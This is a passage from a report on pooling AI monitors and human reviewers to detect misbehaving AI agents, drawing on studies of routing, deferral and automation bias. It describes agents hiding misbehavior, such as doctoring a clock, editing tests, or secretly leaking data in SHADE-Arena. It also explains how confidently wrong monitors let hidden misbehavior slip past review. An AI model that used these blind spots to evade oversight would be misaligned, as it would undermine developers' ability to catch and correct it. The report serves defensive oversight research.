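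Those weights assume an enormous number of cases. In practice, misbehavior is rare, and the number of cases that contain it limits the accuracy of the fit. A random sample of 10,000 cases would include about ten with misbehavior. If the reviewer flagged six of those ten, the reviewer's weight, fitted alone, would have a margin of error of about 1.3, so the evidence from a flag could appear 3.5 times too strong or too weak. With 100 cases of misbehavior, that factor would fall to about 1.5, but adding thousands more harmless cases would barely reduce it.

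A good monitor can even make the fit fail. If it flags all ten real cases, the data put no upper limit on its weight, so the estimate grows toward infinity. This has an 11% chance of happening with a monitor that catches 80% of real cases, and an 82% chance with one that catches 98%. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights.

Adding planted or confirmed misbehavior to the sample raises the base rate, but in logistic regression only the constant b₀ needs correcting. If half of the sample is misbehavior and the true rate is one in 1,000, b₀ should be reduced by the natural logarithm of 999, or 6.91. The other weights can stay the same, but the score will be too extreme if planted cases are easier to spot than real ones.

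### When equal weights are safer

Equal weights avoid these problems because they don't need to be fitted. They make sense when real cases of misbehavior are scarce, the inputs are about equally accurate, and the developer knows whether a high value on each input suggests misbehavior. Dawes's estimate of 15 to 20 cases per input came from tasks with much more balanced outcomes, so when misbehavior is rare, it seems prudent to count only the real cases of misbehavior toward that number.

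Fitted weights can add little when judges are similarly accurate. The nine models in Kohli's panel had error rates between 28% and 36% on the main test, where a plain majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and a vote weighted by accuracy 72.2%. Weights that also accounted for correlations between the judges were unstable, helping on one dataset and doing worse than the majority vote on another. But on a second collection of sentence pairs, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time and the majority vote only 77.7%. Giving every judge an equal vote loses a lot of accuracy if one judge is much better than the rest and the developer can tell which.

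In the example with shared errors, a case flagged only by the monitor is six times as likely to be real as one flagged only by the reviewer, but equal weights would rank them the same. If the developer has a few hundred real cases, it should fit the weights. With only ten, equal weights or weights fitted with a heavy penalty are probably better.

### When a person and a machine beat two of a kind

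*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) shows when a person and a machine together are more accurate than two people or two machines. In the experiment, 145 people sorted photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, bear and truck, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They made 28,997 judgments on 1,200 photographs, each shown at four levels of visual noise. Five neural networks classified the same images.

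Their model gives each judge a hidden score for every category. Let d be the strength of a judge's signal, meaning how far the correct category's score tends to stand out compared with the random spread in the scores. When the spreads are the same, the pair's accuracy depends on a quantity R:

person and machine: R² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ·d_H·d_M) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here H is the human, M is the machine, and ρ is the correlation between their scores given the truth. For two equally strong judges, the formula reduces to 2d² ÷ (1 + ρ), which is Clemen and Winkler's formula for a group of two. The hybrid is better than both a pair of people and a pair of machines if its R is larger than each of theirs.

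The correlations were approximately 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks. If all are equally strong, a hybrid pair of one person and one network counts as 1.50 independent judges, two people as 1.23 and two networks as 1.17. If their strengths differ, the hybrid beats both other pairs only when the network's signal is between 0.79 and 1.39 times as strong as the person's. In the experiment, Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that the hybrid won only when the person and the network performed at similar levels. Some hybrids with AlexNet, a weak network, did not beat two people.

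Developers may care more about a different comparison, whether a reviewer improves on the monitor alone. The same formula gives the gain:

R² − d_M² = (d_H − ρ·d_M)² ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Adding the reviewer gives no gain when the reviewer's strength is ρ times the monitor's. At a correlation of 0.33, a reviewer as strong as the monitor raises R by 23%, but a reviewer half as strong raises it by less than 2%. At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker reviewer would add nothing. People's judgments of transcripts may be more correlated with a language model's than their judgments of photographs are with a neural network's, so a developer should measure the correlation instead of using the 0.33 from photographs.

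Confidence ratings helped as well. At the highest noise level, hybrid pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only the two chosen categories. Adding both judges' confidence and a correction for the categories each tended to confuse raised this to 74.8%. Leaving out the human's confidence lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, and leaving out the machine's lowered it by 4.7, probably because the network gave a probability for each of the 16 categories while the person gave one rating. Still, asking reviewers how sure they are takes almost no effort.

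### Weighting verdicts by confidence

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced this Bayesian model with a logistic regression. Each judge contributes one number. Its size is the judge's confidence, and its sign depends on which answer the judge chose. For a human and a machine,

log-odds of the first answer = b₀ + b_H·x_H + b_M·x_M

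Suppose a reviewer rates confidence from 1 to 100 and the fitted b_H is 0.03. A flag with a confidence of 90 adds 2.7 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 15. A flag with a confidence of 20 adds 0.6, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

Yáñez and colleagues' main test used 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts, each with one real abstract and one whose results GPT-4 had altered. 171 neuroscience experts each saw three pairs, picked the abstract they thought was real, and rated their confidence on a slider. After exclusions, 503 judgments remained. The machines were three sizes of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Each model chose the abstract whose text it could predict better, and the size of the difference served as its confidence. To test the regression, the researchers fitted it to 99 pairs and used it to predict the remaining one, repeating this for every pair.

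The language models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding a human improved every team of one, two or three models. Pairing a model with a human also worked better than pairing it with another model. The regression also outperformed the Bayesian model, and it ran in seconds, while the Bayesian model would have taken an estimated 12 to 13 days.

The gain depended on confidence. When Yáñez and colleagues kept the verdicts but set every confidence to the same value, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one. But on Steyvers and colleagues' noisy photographs, human–machine teams did equally well with and without confidence weighting, partly because the networks gave high probabilities to almost everything. *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation* also found no benefit from confidence weighting, in a ranking exercise where confidence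 did not predict who was right. Before using reviewers' confidence, a developer should therefore check at least that surer ratings are more often correct.

The neuroscience result is also a favorable case for human input. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models that were not the best available and test items on which the models' lead over people was small, because a person can add less to a much stronger machine. Exactly half of the abstracts were real, so the regression had plenty of examples of both answers.

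### Pooling physicians and language models

Medical diagnosis is a larger test, with thousands of possible answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors, with 40,762 physician responses. They asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to rank their five most likely diagnoses for each of the same cases.

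Each diagnosis on a source's list scored the source's weight divided by the diagnosis's rank on that list, and the diagnosis with the highest total across lists came first. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists only a blood clot in the lung, and a model with a weight of 1.2 lists pneumonia first and the clot second. The clot scores 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and pneumonia scores 1.2, so the clot ranks first even though the model has more weight and put pneumonia first.

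Zöller and colleagues learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Each language model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases. A developer whose reviewers each rate few cases could also use one shared weight for them, since separate weights would be unreliable.

The five models combined outperformed 85% of the physicians. Adding one physician still improved the accuracy of every individual model. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a single physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, and groups of five physicians named it 55% to 65% of the time. Language models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong.

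These gains are probably larger than they would be in a hospital. Zöller and colleagues call them an upper bound, because the platform's editors chose cases for their teaching value and may have left out routine and extremely difficult ones. The language models are also old, and stronger models would miss fewer diagnoses, leaving fewer for physicians to catch.

The gains may be smaller still for monitoring if the monitor and the reviewer only answer yes or no, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always agree. Diagnosticians who are wrong often name different diseases, so the correct diagnosis tends to get more votes than any single wrong one. A developer could recover some of this advantage by asking the monitor and the reviewer what the agent did and where in the transcript it did it. If both flag a run but one points to an edited test and the other to a network call, their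 agreement is weaker evidence than if both had pointed to the same action.

This kind of pooling also requires a human rating for every case it scores. The company with 100,000 cases and 500 ratings a week could pool only 0.5% of them, so it would first have to choose which cases people should rate.

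## Dividing cases between monitor and reviewer

A developer who can't pay humans to rate every case can use the monitor's verdict when its confidence is high and send the remaining cases to reviewers. This is called confidence-based routing, or hybridization in some papers. Each case gets one verdict, from the monitor or a reviewer, so no pooling is needed.

### The routing rule

For each case, the monitor produces a verdict and a confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that the verdict is right. If the confidence is above a threshold, T, the monitor's verdict stands. Otherwise the case goes to a reviewer, whose rating becomes the verdict.

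Suppose a share s of all cases goes to reviewers. Then

accuracy with routing = A + s·(H_d − A_d)

where A is the monitor's accuracy on all cases, and H_d and A_d are the reviewers' and the monitor's accuracy on the deferred cases. Reviewers who are worse than the monitor overall can still improve the result, provided they are better on the cases they receive.

Many monitors give a suspicion score but no separate measure of confidence. A score near 0 indicates high confidence that the case is harmless, a score near 1 indicates high confidence that it is misbehavior, and scores in between indicate uncertainty. *StepShield* (2026) uses such scores to divide the individual steps of an agent's work between a monitor and a language model, which takes the human reviewer's place. The monitor, which is free and matches text patterns, decides the 74.2% of steps that it scores at 0.40 or below or at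 0.80 or above. The language model judges the other 25.8%. At that rate, the company with 100,000 cases a week would need 25,800 human ratings but can pay for only 500.

The uncertain range can also be far from 50%. At a base rate of 0.1%, a flag from the monitor described earlier raises the probability of misbehavior to only 1.9%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would judge every flagged case "harmless" with 98% confidence, and if only cases below 90% confidence went to a reviewer, none of these would. The rule for choosing which cases to review should therefore depend on how much harm each kind of error does.

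### Learning when to defer

Learning to defer is the trained form of routing. Instead of picking a threshold by hand, the developer uses past cases to train a router, which predicts whether the monitor or a person would do better on a new case. The method grew out of research on classifiers that may decline to answer, which *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces back to 1970. The basic rule, as *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives it, is to consult an expert when the expected reduction in error is worth more than the fee:

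defer if (expected loss from the monitor's verdict) − (expected loss from the reviewer's verdict) > cost of the review

Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a missed act of sabotage as 99 and a review as 0.2, and reviewers are always right. If the probability of sabotage is p, the expected loss is 99p from passing the case and 1 − p from raising an alarm. A review is worthwhile when both exceed 0.2, which means p is between about 0.2% and 80%. With a 1.9% probability of sabotage, all 5,093 flagged cases in the earlier example would qualify. The company would have to rank them by how much a review is expected to reduce the loss and send only the top 500 to reviewers. If reviewers made mistakes, reviews would reduce the loss by less, so the range would be narrower.

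Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, tested CoDoC, a router that decides whether to accept a diagnostic AI's reading of a medical image or defer to a clinician. CoDoC leaves the AI unchanged and uses only its score. To train the router, a hospital needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome, such as a biopsy result, for each past case. For every possible score, CoDoC estimates how the true positive and false positive rates would change if the clinician decided the cases with that score. It defers to the clinician wherever the change is an improvement, given how heavily the hospital weighs missed disease against false alarms.

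When the past data include only a few sick patients, many thresholds fit equally well, and some work badly on new patients. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing its estimates across neighboring scores. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing helped when data were scarce and made almost no difference when they were plentiful. A developer with a few dozen confirmed cases of misbehavior would probably benefit from smoothing too.

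The largest breast cancer test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two readers normally check each image and a third may settle disagreements. The table compares that procedure with the AI alone and with a version of CoDoC that sends the cases it defers through the same procedure.

| Who decides | True positive rate | False positive rate | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
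| AI alone | 64.9% | 6.1% | 0 |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 3.9% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC | 68.3% | 3.1% | 0.7 |

CoDoC found about as many cancers as the readers did, with fewer false alarms and a third of the work. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, but the reduction is about 20% when calculated from the rounded rates in the table.

Routing did not always help. In a test on chest X-rays from tuberculosis clinics in Dhaka, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems but not the two most accurate ones. To find out whether a better router could have done more, Dvijotham and colleagues trained one on the test cases and allowed it to defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. It still hardly improved on the two best systems. A developer could run the same check before building a router, because if a router trained on the test cases can't beat the monitor,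 no rule that relies on the monitor's score will.

These simulations used old images for which the clinicians' opinions were already on record, so they don't show how clinicians would perform if they received only the cases the AI found difficult.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested routing on a task closer to overseeing AI. The cases were 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. For each sentence, three trained fact-checkers had judged whether it was accurate, and their majority verdict counted as the truth.

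The AI fact-checker was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence and kept the runs that passed a format check, about 33 on average. The AI's answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of kept runs that gave that verdict. A confidence of 0.62 means that about 21 of 33 runs agreed.

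The human raters were 475 online participants without special training in fact-checking, and each sentence got 5.5 ratings on average. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote). The AI was right 87.7% of the time. When Jain and colleagues used the human majority vote wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

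The table shows where the gain came from. Its first row follows from the other two.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | about 82% |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The 280 deferred sentences were 14.6% of the total, and people did 10.8 points better than the AI on them. Multiplying the two gives an overall gain of 1.6 points, or about 30 more correct verdicts. People would have done worse than the AI on the other 1,638 sentences, so routing left those sentences to the AI.

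By the same figures, routing missed roughly 125 of the AI's errors, out of about 236. The AI's confidence on those sentences was above the threshold, so no person would have seen them. Even if the raters had judged all 280 deferred sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it was among those that worked best on these same 1,918 sentences. They had no separate set to test it on, so the measured gain is probably a little too high. But the gain is unlikely to be pure luck, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and 0.62 worked again with new ratings in a later round.

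### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer who receives a deferred case could also see what the monitor found. This may not help, because the monitor is least reliable on deferred cases. Jain and colleagues tested whether it does in ten parallel experiments, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked alone, while the others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts or confidence.

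Showing raters the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. The table compares individual raters who saw this evidence with those who worked alone and those who saw nearly everything.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
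| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided people when it was wrong. They over-relied on the AI, following wrong verdicts where they would have done better alone. Over-reliance also appeared when raters saw the verdict with the AI's confidence. When they saw only the verdict, the drop was too small to be statistically significant.

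Two other remedies did not work. Raters who saw a pair of AI write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than people working alone. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate for at least 80% accuracy, but this did not reduce over-reliance.

They then repeated the evidence experiment with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy with routing to 91.3%. The evidence may not account for all of the improvement from 89.3%, because this round was open to people who had taken part before and had some practice.

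Practice mattered a great deal. In a later wave, unaided individuals from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing the deferred sentences to their majority vote gave 90.3% accuracy overall, and also showing them the evidence gave 90.5%, no detectable improvement. Showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

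This suggests that developers should show reviewers the relevant lines of a transcript but withhold the monitor's score and reasoning, at least until reviewers have recorded their own ratings. Developers should also keep testing whether showing these lines still helps, since reviewers who rate transcripts every week may get enough practice to do without them.

### Results on a wider range of tasks

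That study covered only fact-checking, and its AI had been trained for the task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,886 items from nine sources, including reading comprehension, graduate-level science, fact-finding and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence. At least three online participants also answered each item.

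The deception items came from three sets of transcripts, and the question was whether the AI assistant's behavior was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor tries to get a user to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. In Web of Lies, an assistant defends false answers to factual questions. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an ordinary office task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, such as leaking private information. All three sets also contain harmless transcripts for comparison.

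Xu and colleagues left out one source of easy questions, on which the AI was right 98.3% of the time. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the thresholds and the other 952 to test them. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test items and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four items, better than the AI alone.

The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items, so even a perfect router could have gained at most about nine points. The actual routing rules achieved about a twentieth of that gain. Across conditions, they kept the AI's answer for roughly 93% to 99% of items.

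This study can't show that routing is useless. Its statistical power was about 5%, so if the true gain were 0.4 points, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in 20. The participants were not experts, although some questions call for a graduate degree in chemistry or physics. The study tested only GPT-5-mini, which may have seen some of the public test questions in training.

A larger study from October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), has fewer of these problems and found no gain on average. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by agents and examples of deception, and paired the human answers with those of two stronger models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The human majority was right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items, people were right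 and Sonnet was wrong, so a router that always chose correctly between them would have reached 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues then tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–AI pairing. On average, routing was 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. Even this result overstates routing's accuracy, because they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

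Both studies also tried helping the human raters, with discouraging results. When Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, they were right on 20.6% of the items Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. On detailed unsafe plans by agents, accuracy was 81.2% with help and 89.7% without. These comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. But they fit a result from Xu and colleagues, who showed people the AI's two most likely answers. Even when the AI was wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

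Xu and colleagues also had the AI break each item into subtasks, with people answering only those on which the AI's confidence was low. The method got all 17 deception items in this test wrong. In one transcript, a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI produced ten subtasks on gardening topics such as weeds and groundcover, and none on whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

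### Why routing worked in one study and not the others

Jain and colleagues point to two conditions that held in their study. The AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, and its errors differed from people's.

Calibration means that confidence matches the observed frequency of being right, so that about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct. Routing also requires confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that is right on 77% of cases and reports 77% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to send to a person. A common measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 if the separation is perfect and 0.5 if it is no better than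 chance.

The second condition matters because a person who fails on the same cases as the AI can't correct it. In the fact-checking study, people's accuracy fell much less than the AI's on the deferred sentences, so they were more accurate than the AI on those sentences.

On most of the items that Xu and colleagues tested, the AI's confidence was informative, but people had too little to add. Confidence predicted whether the AI was right with an AUROC of 0.81 on a mixed set of 191 items. People were so much less accurate than the AI overall that they did not outperform it even on the 122 test items where it was least confident. The AI was right on 37.7% of those items and the human majority on 35.2%.

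On deception, the monitor and the reviewers made different errors, but confidence didn't predict which answers were wrong. Xu and colleagues tested 19 measures of confidence and 20 recalibrated versions on the 306 deception transcripts, and all of them had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Recalibration can't fix this, because it changes the confidence values without adding information about which answers are wrong.

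Yet people and the AI noticed different things in these transcripts. In Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation that the AI missed, such as a tutor steering the conversation toward a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats that people missed. In SHADE-Arena, the two disagreed on 60% of transcripts. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so a good router could have improved accuracy a lot.

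Neither judged the SHADE-Arena transcripts well, though. The AI was right on 59% of the 106 transcripts, less than the 67% it would have scored by calling them all suspicious. Xu and colleagues had removed the agents' written reasoning because it made deception too easy to detect. A developer's monitor often has access to that reasoning, so its confidence might be more informative.

The results of Shi and colleagues are harder to explain, because both conditions seem to have held to some extent. Human errors correlated with the models' errors at 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models, and the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. A likely reason is that many questions a model is unsure about are hard for people too. The router has to find cases that the AI gets wrong and people get right, but low confidence indicates only that the AI is likely to be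 wrong.

### When the monitor is confidently wrong

Deception makes the first condition especially hard to meet. If an agent hides its misbehavior well, its transcript looks harmless and the monitor gives it a low suspicion score, which the routing rule treats as a confident verdict. If only runs with middle scores went to reviewers, no reviewer would have seen the run with the doctored clock, which the monitor scored 0.

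Deferring a wider range of scores to reviewers doesn't help catch the bad cases that a monitor scores near 0 until the range includes those scores, and almost all the harmless cases score near 0 too. Suppose a monitor misses 20 of the 100 bad cases in a week's 100,000, and its scores don't distinguish those 20 from the harmless cases it passed. If the company used all 500 of its weekly ratings on cases the monitor had passed, it would find about one missed case every ten weeks. Reviewers wouldn't learn of the problem from the deferred cases, since those never include the monitor's worst errors.

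Researchers have therefore looked for signals other than confidence, such as a probe that uses the monitor's activations to estimate whether its verdict is wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested such probes on models that answered numerical questions about finance. On one of two test sets, between 5% and 19% of all answers, depending on the model family, were wrong even though the model gave the same answer every time. Among all the answers that a model gave unanimously, measures based on its output were close to chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, while the probes had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77. But a probe trained on one task lost its advantage on another, so a developer would have to retrain it for each kind of case.

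A probe can also detect an error without showing whether it affects the model's answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes on errors inserted into the text that five models were reasoning about. The probes detected the errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, but did not predict whether an error would reach the final answer. A router that relied on these probes could send reviewers many cases where the final answer was right despite the error.

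It may be better to train the router to recognize cases where asking for help would change the outcome. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) did this for a small language model that can pass questions to a larger one. Fixed measures, such as how much the small model's repeated answers varied, did not reliably predict when to pass a question on. A probe trained to recognize these cases did better, but the test had only 26 questions. To train such a router for monitoring, a developer would need cases that the monitor got wrong and reviewers got right. These must include some that the monitor confidently cleared, so reviewers would have to rate cases that ordinary routing never sends them.

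Developers could also divide cases by type. The Hidden Agenda results suggest sending possible social manipulation to people and technical threats to the monitor, regardless of the monitor's confidence. Xu and colleagues noticed this pattern after the fact in only 100 transcripts, so developers should test it on new transcripts before relying on it. They should also retest any such rule when the monitor changes. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) warns that routing thresholds may not carry over to new models, prompts or tasks.

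## When the reviewer has the final word

Routing sends each case to either the monitor or a reviewer. More commonly, the monitor flags a case and a reviewer who can see the flag makes the final decision about what to do. No formula combines the reviewer's rating with the monitor's score, so the reviewer has to combine them mentally.

### What the reviewer has to work out

Suppose a reviewer at the company with 100,000 cases a week opens a flagged transcript. Before the reviewer reads it, the chance that it contains misbehavior is 1.9%, because only 1.9% of this company's flags are correct.

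The reviewer then reads the transcript and finds it suspicious. With the likelihood ratios from the earlier example, this raises the probability to 19% if the reviewer and the monitor make independent errors, but only to 3.3% if they make the same errors.

To get this right, the reviewer needs to know the base rate, the monitor's error rates and how much their own suspicion overlaps with the monitor's, none of which is in the transcript. They also have to consider how bad each mistake would be. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, even a 3.3% chance of misbehavior justifies an alarm, but if the two are equally bad, a 19% chance doesn't.

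### People with AI against the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so the analysis mostly tests people in the arbiter role.

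They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive g in the table means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
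| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of answers | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that create content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

AI helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the more accurate of the two alone.

The gains and losses depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and reached 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and reached 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues guess that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI, which fits both results.

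Giving reviewers the final word is a problem when they are less accurate than their monitor. A developer could easily miss this by measuring only whether reviewers do better with the monitor's help, because they probably do.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the loss again in studies of generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, points out that the team's earlier meta-analysis found no overall effect when it used only the studies from 2022 and 2023, so the loss might have been limited to older systems. For the new meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, the team used AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the numbers. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two, people or AI, by 0.35. The margins of error are too wide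 to say that the loss has grown since 2024.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether the person improved on it. The agents may also have made mistakes that went unnoticed, because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. And results varied so much between experiments that neither average is a good prediction for a particular company.

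Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind, too few to show whether dividing the work helps. The newer analysis has more, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways too. In monitoring, software might check whether an agent touched the scoring code, while a person judges whether the task gave the agent a reason to.

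### How radiologists combine an AI's reading with their own

Meta-analyses show that people lose accuracy when they combine an AI's verdict with their own, but they don't show how. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment to find out. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Some of the radiologists came from radiology companies, which the researchers paid, and others were staff contributed by a Vietnamese hospital group. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also saw an AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the X-ray. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

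The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its probabilities, they moved their own estimates toward them, reducing the gap by 18%. Yet on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the right answer. (The specialists who set the right answer had seen the history too, which may account for part of this.)

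The AI helped the radiologists when it gave a condition a very low probability and made them do worse when it gave an intermediate one, and these effects averaged out to zero. More information would never make someone who updated correctly worse off on average, so the radiologists must have been making mistakes.

To identify them, Agarwal and colleagues used the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients both with and without the AI. They fitted this model:

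log-odds with the AI = b × (evidence in the AI's prediction) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

If a radiologist updates correctly, b and d are both 1, and the evidence term counts only what the AI's prediction adds to what the radiologist already knows. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much too little weight. They also treated that evidence as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

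Giving the AI too little weight is fairly harmless. A person who makes only that mistake moves in the right direction but stops short, so the AI still helps. Ignoring the overlap is worse because it can move someone in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 60%, and the AI's estimate is 30%. Since 30% is three times the usual rate, it looks like further evidence of disease, so a radiologist using the estimated weights would go from 60% to 67%. But the AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account. If the AI usually gives about 50% to X-rays that this radiologist puts at 60%, then 30% is a reason for the radiologist to lower the estimate.

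The radiologists' estimates fit this pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. A transcript reviewer could make the same mistake with a monitor's score of 4 out of 10. That score looks high because most runs get zero, but it may be low for a run with such an obvious edit to a test file.

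Using the same data, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that combined the AI's probabilities with the estimates radiologists made when they had the patient's history but not the AI's prediction. The combination had an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.85 for the AI alone. But when the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and combined the information themselves, their average accuracy did not improve. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct the mistakes radiologists make in using the predictions, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

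### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to favor an automated suggestion over other evidence, and its main harm is over-reliance on wrong verdicts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

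| Readers | Errors when the suggestion was right | Errors when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers did clearly better than the others but still made errors more than half the time.

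These figures don't directly measure over-reliance, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones instead of with no suggestion. Some of the gap arises because readers given a wrong suggestion also lost the help of a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions that the suggestions didn't come from a real AI, so the error rates can't be generalized directly to practice.

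In July 2026, Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham compared mammogram reading with and without AI assistance. Their test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 where the AI missed a cancer and 14 where it raised a false alarm (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time. A low score from a monitor could have the same effect on someone checking a transcript. In the run with the doctored clock, the reviewer might have skimmed past the change after seeing the monitor's score of 0.

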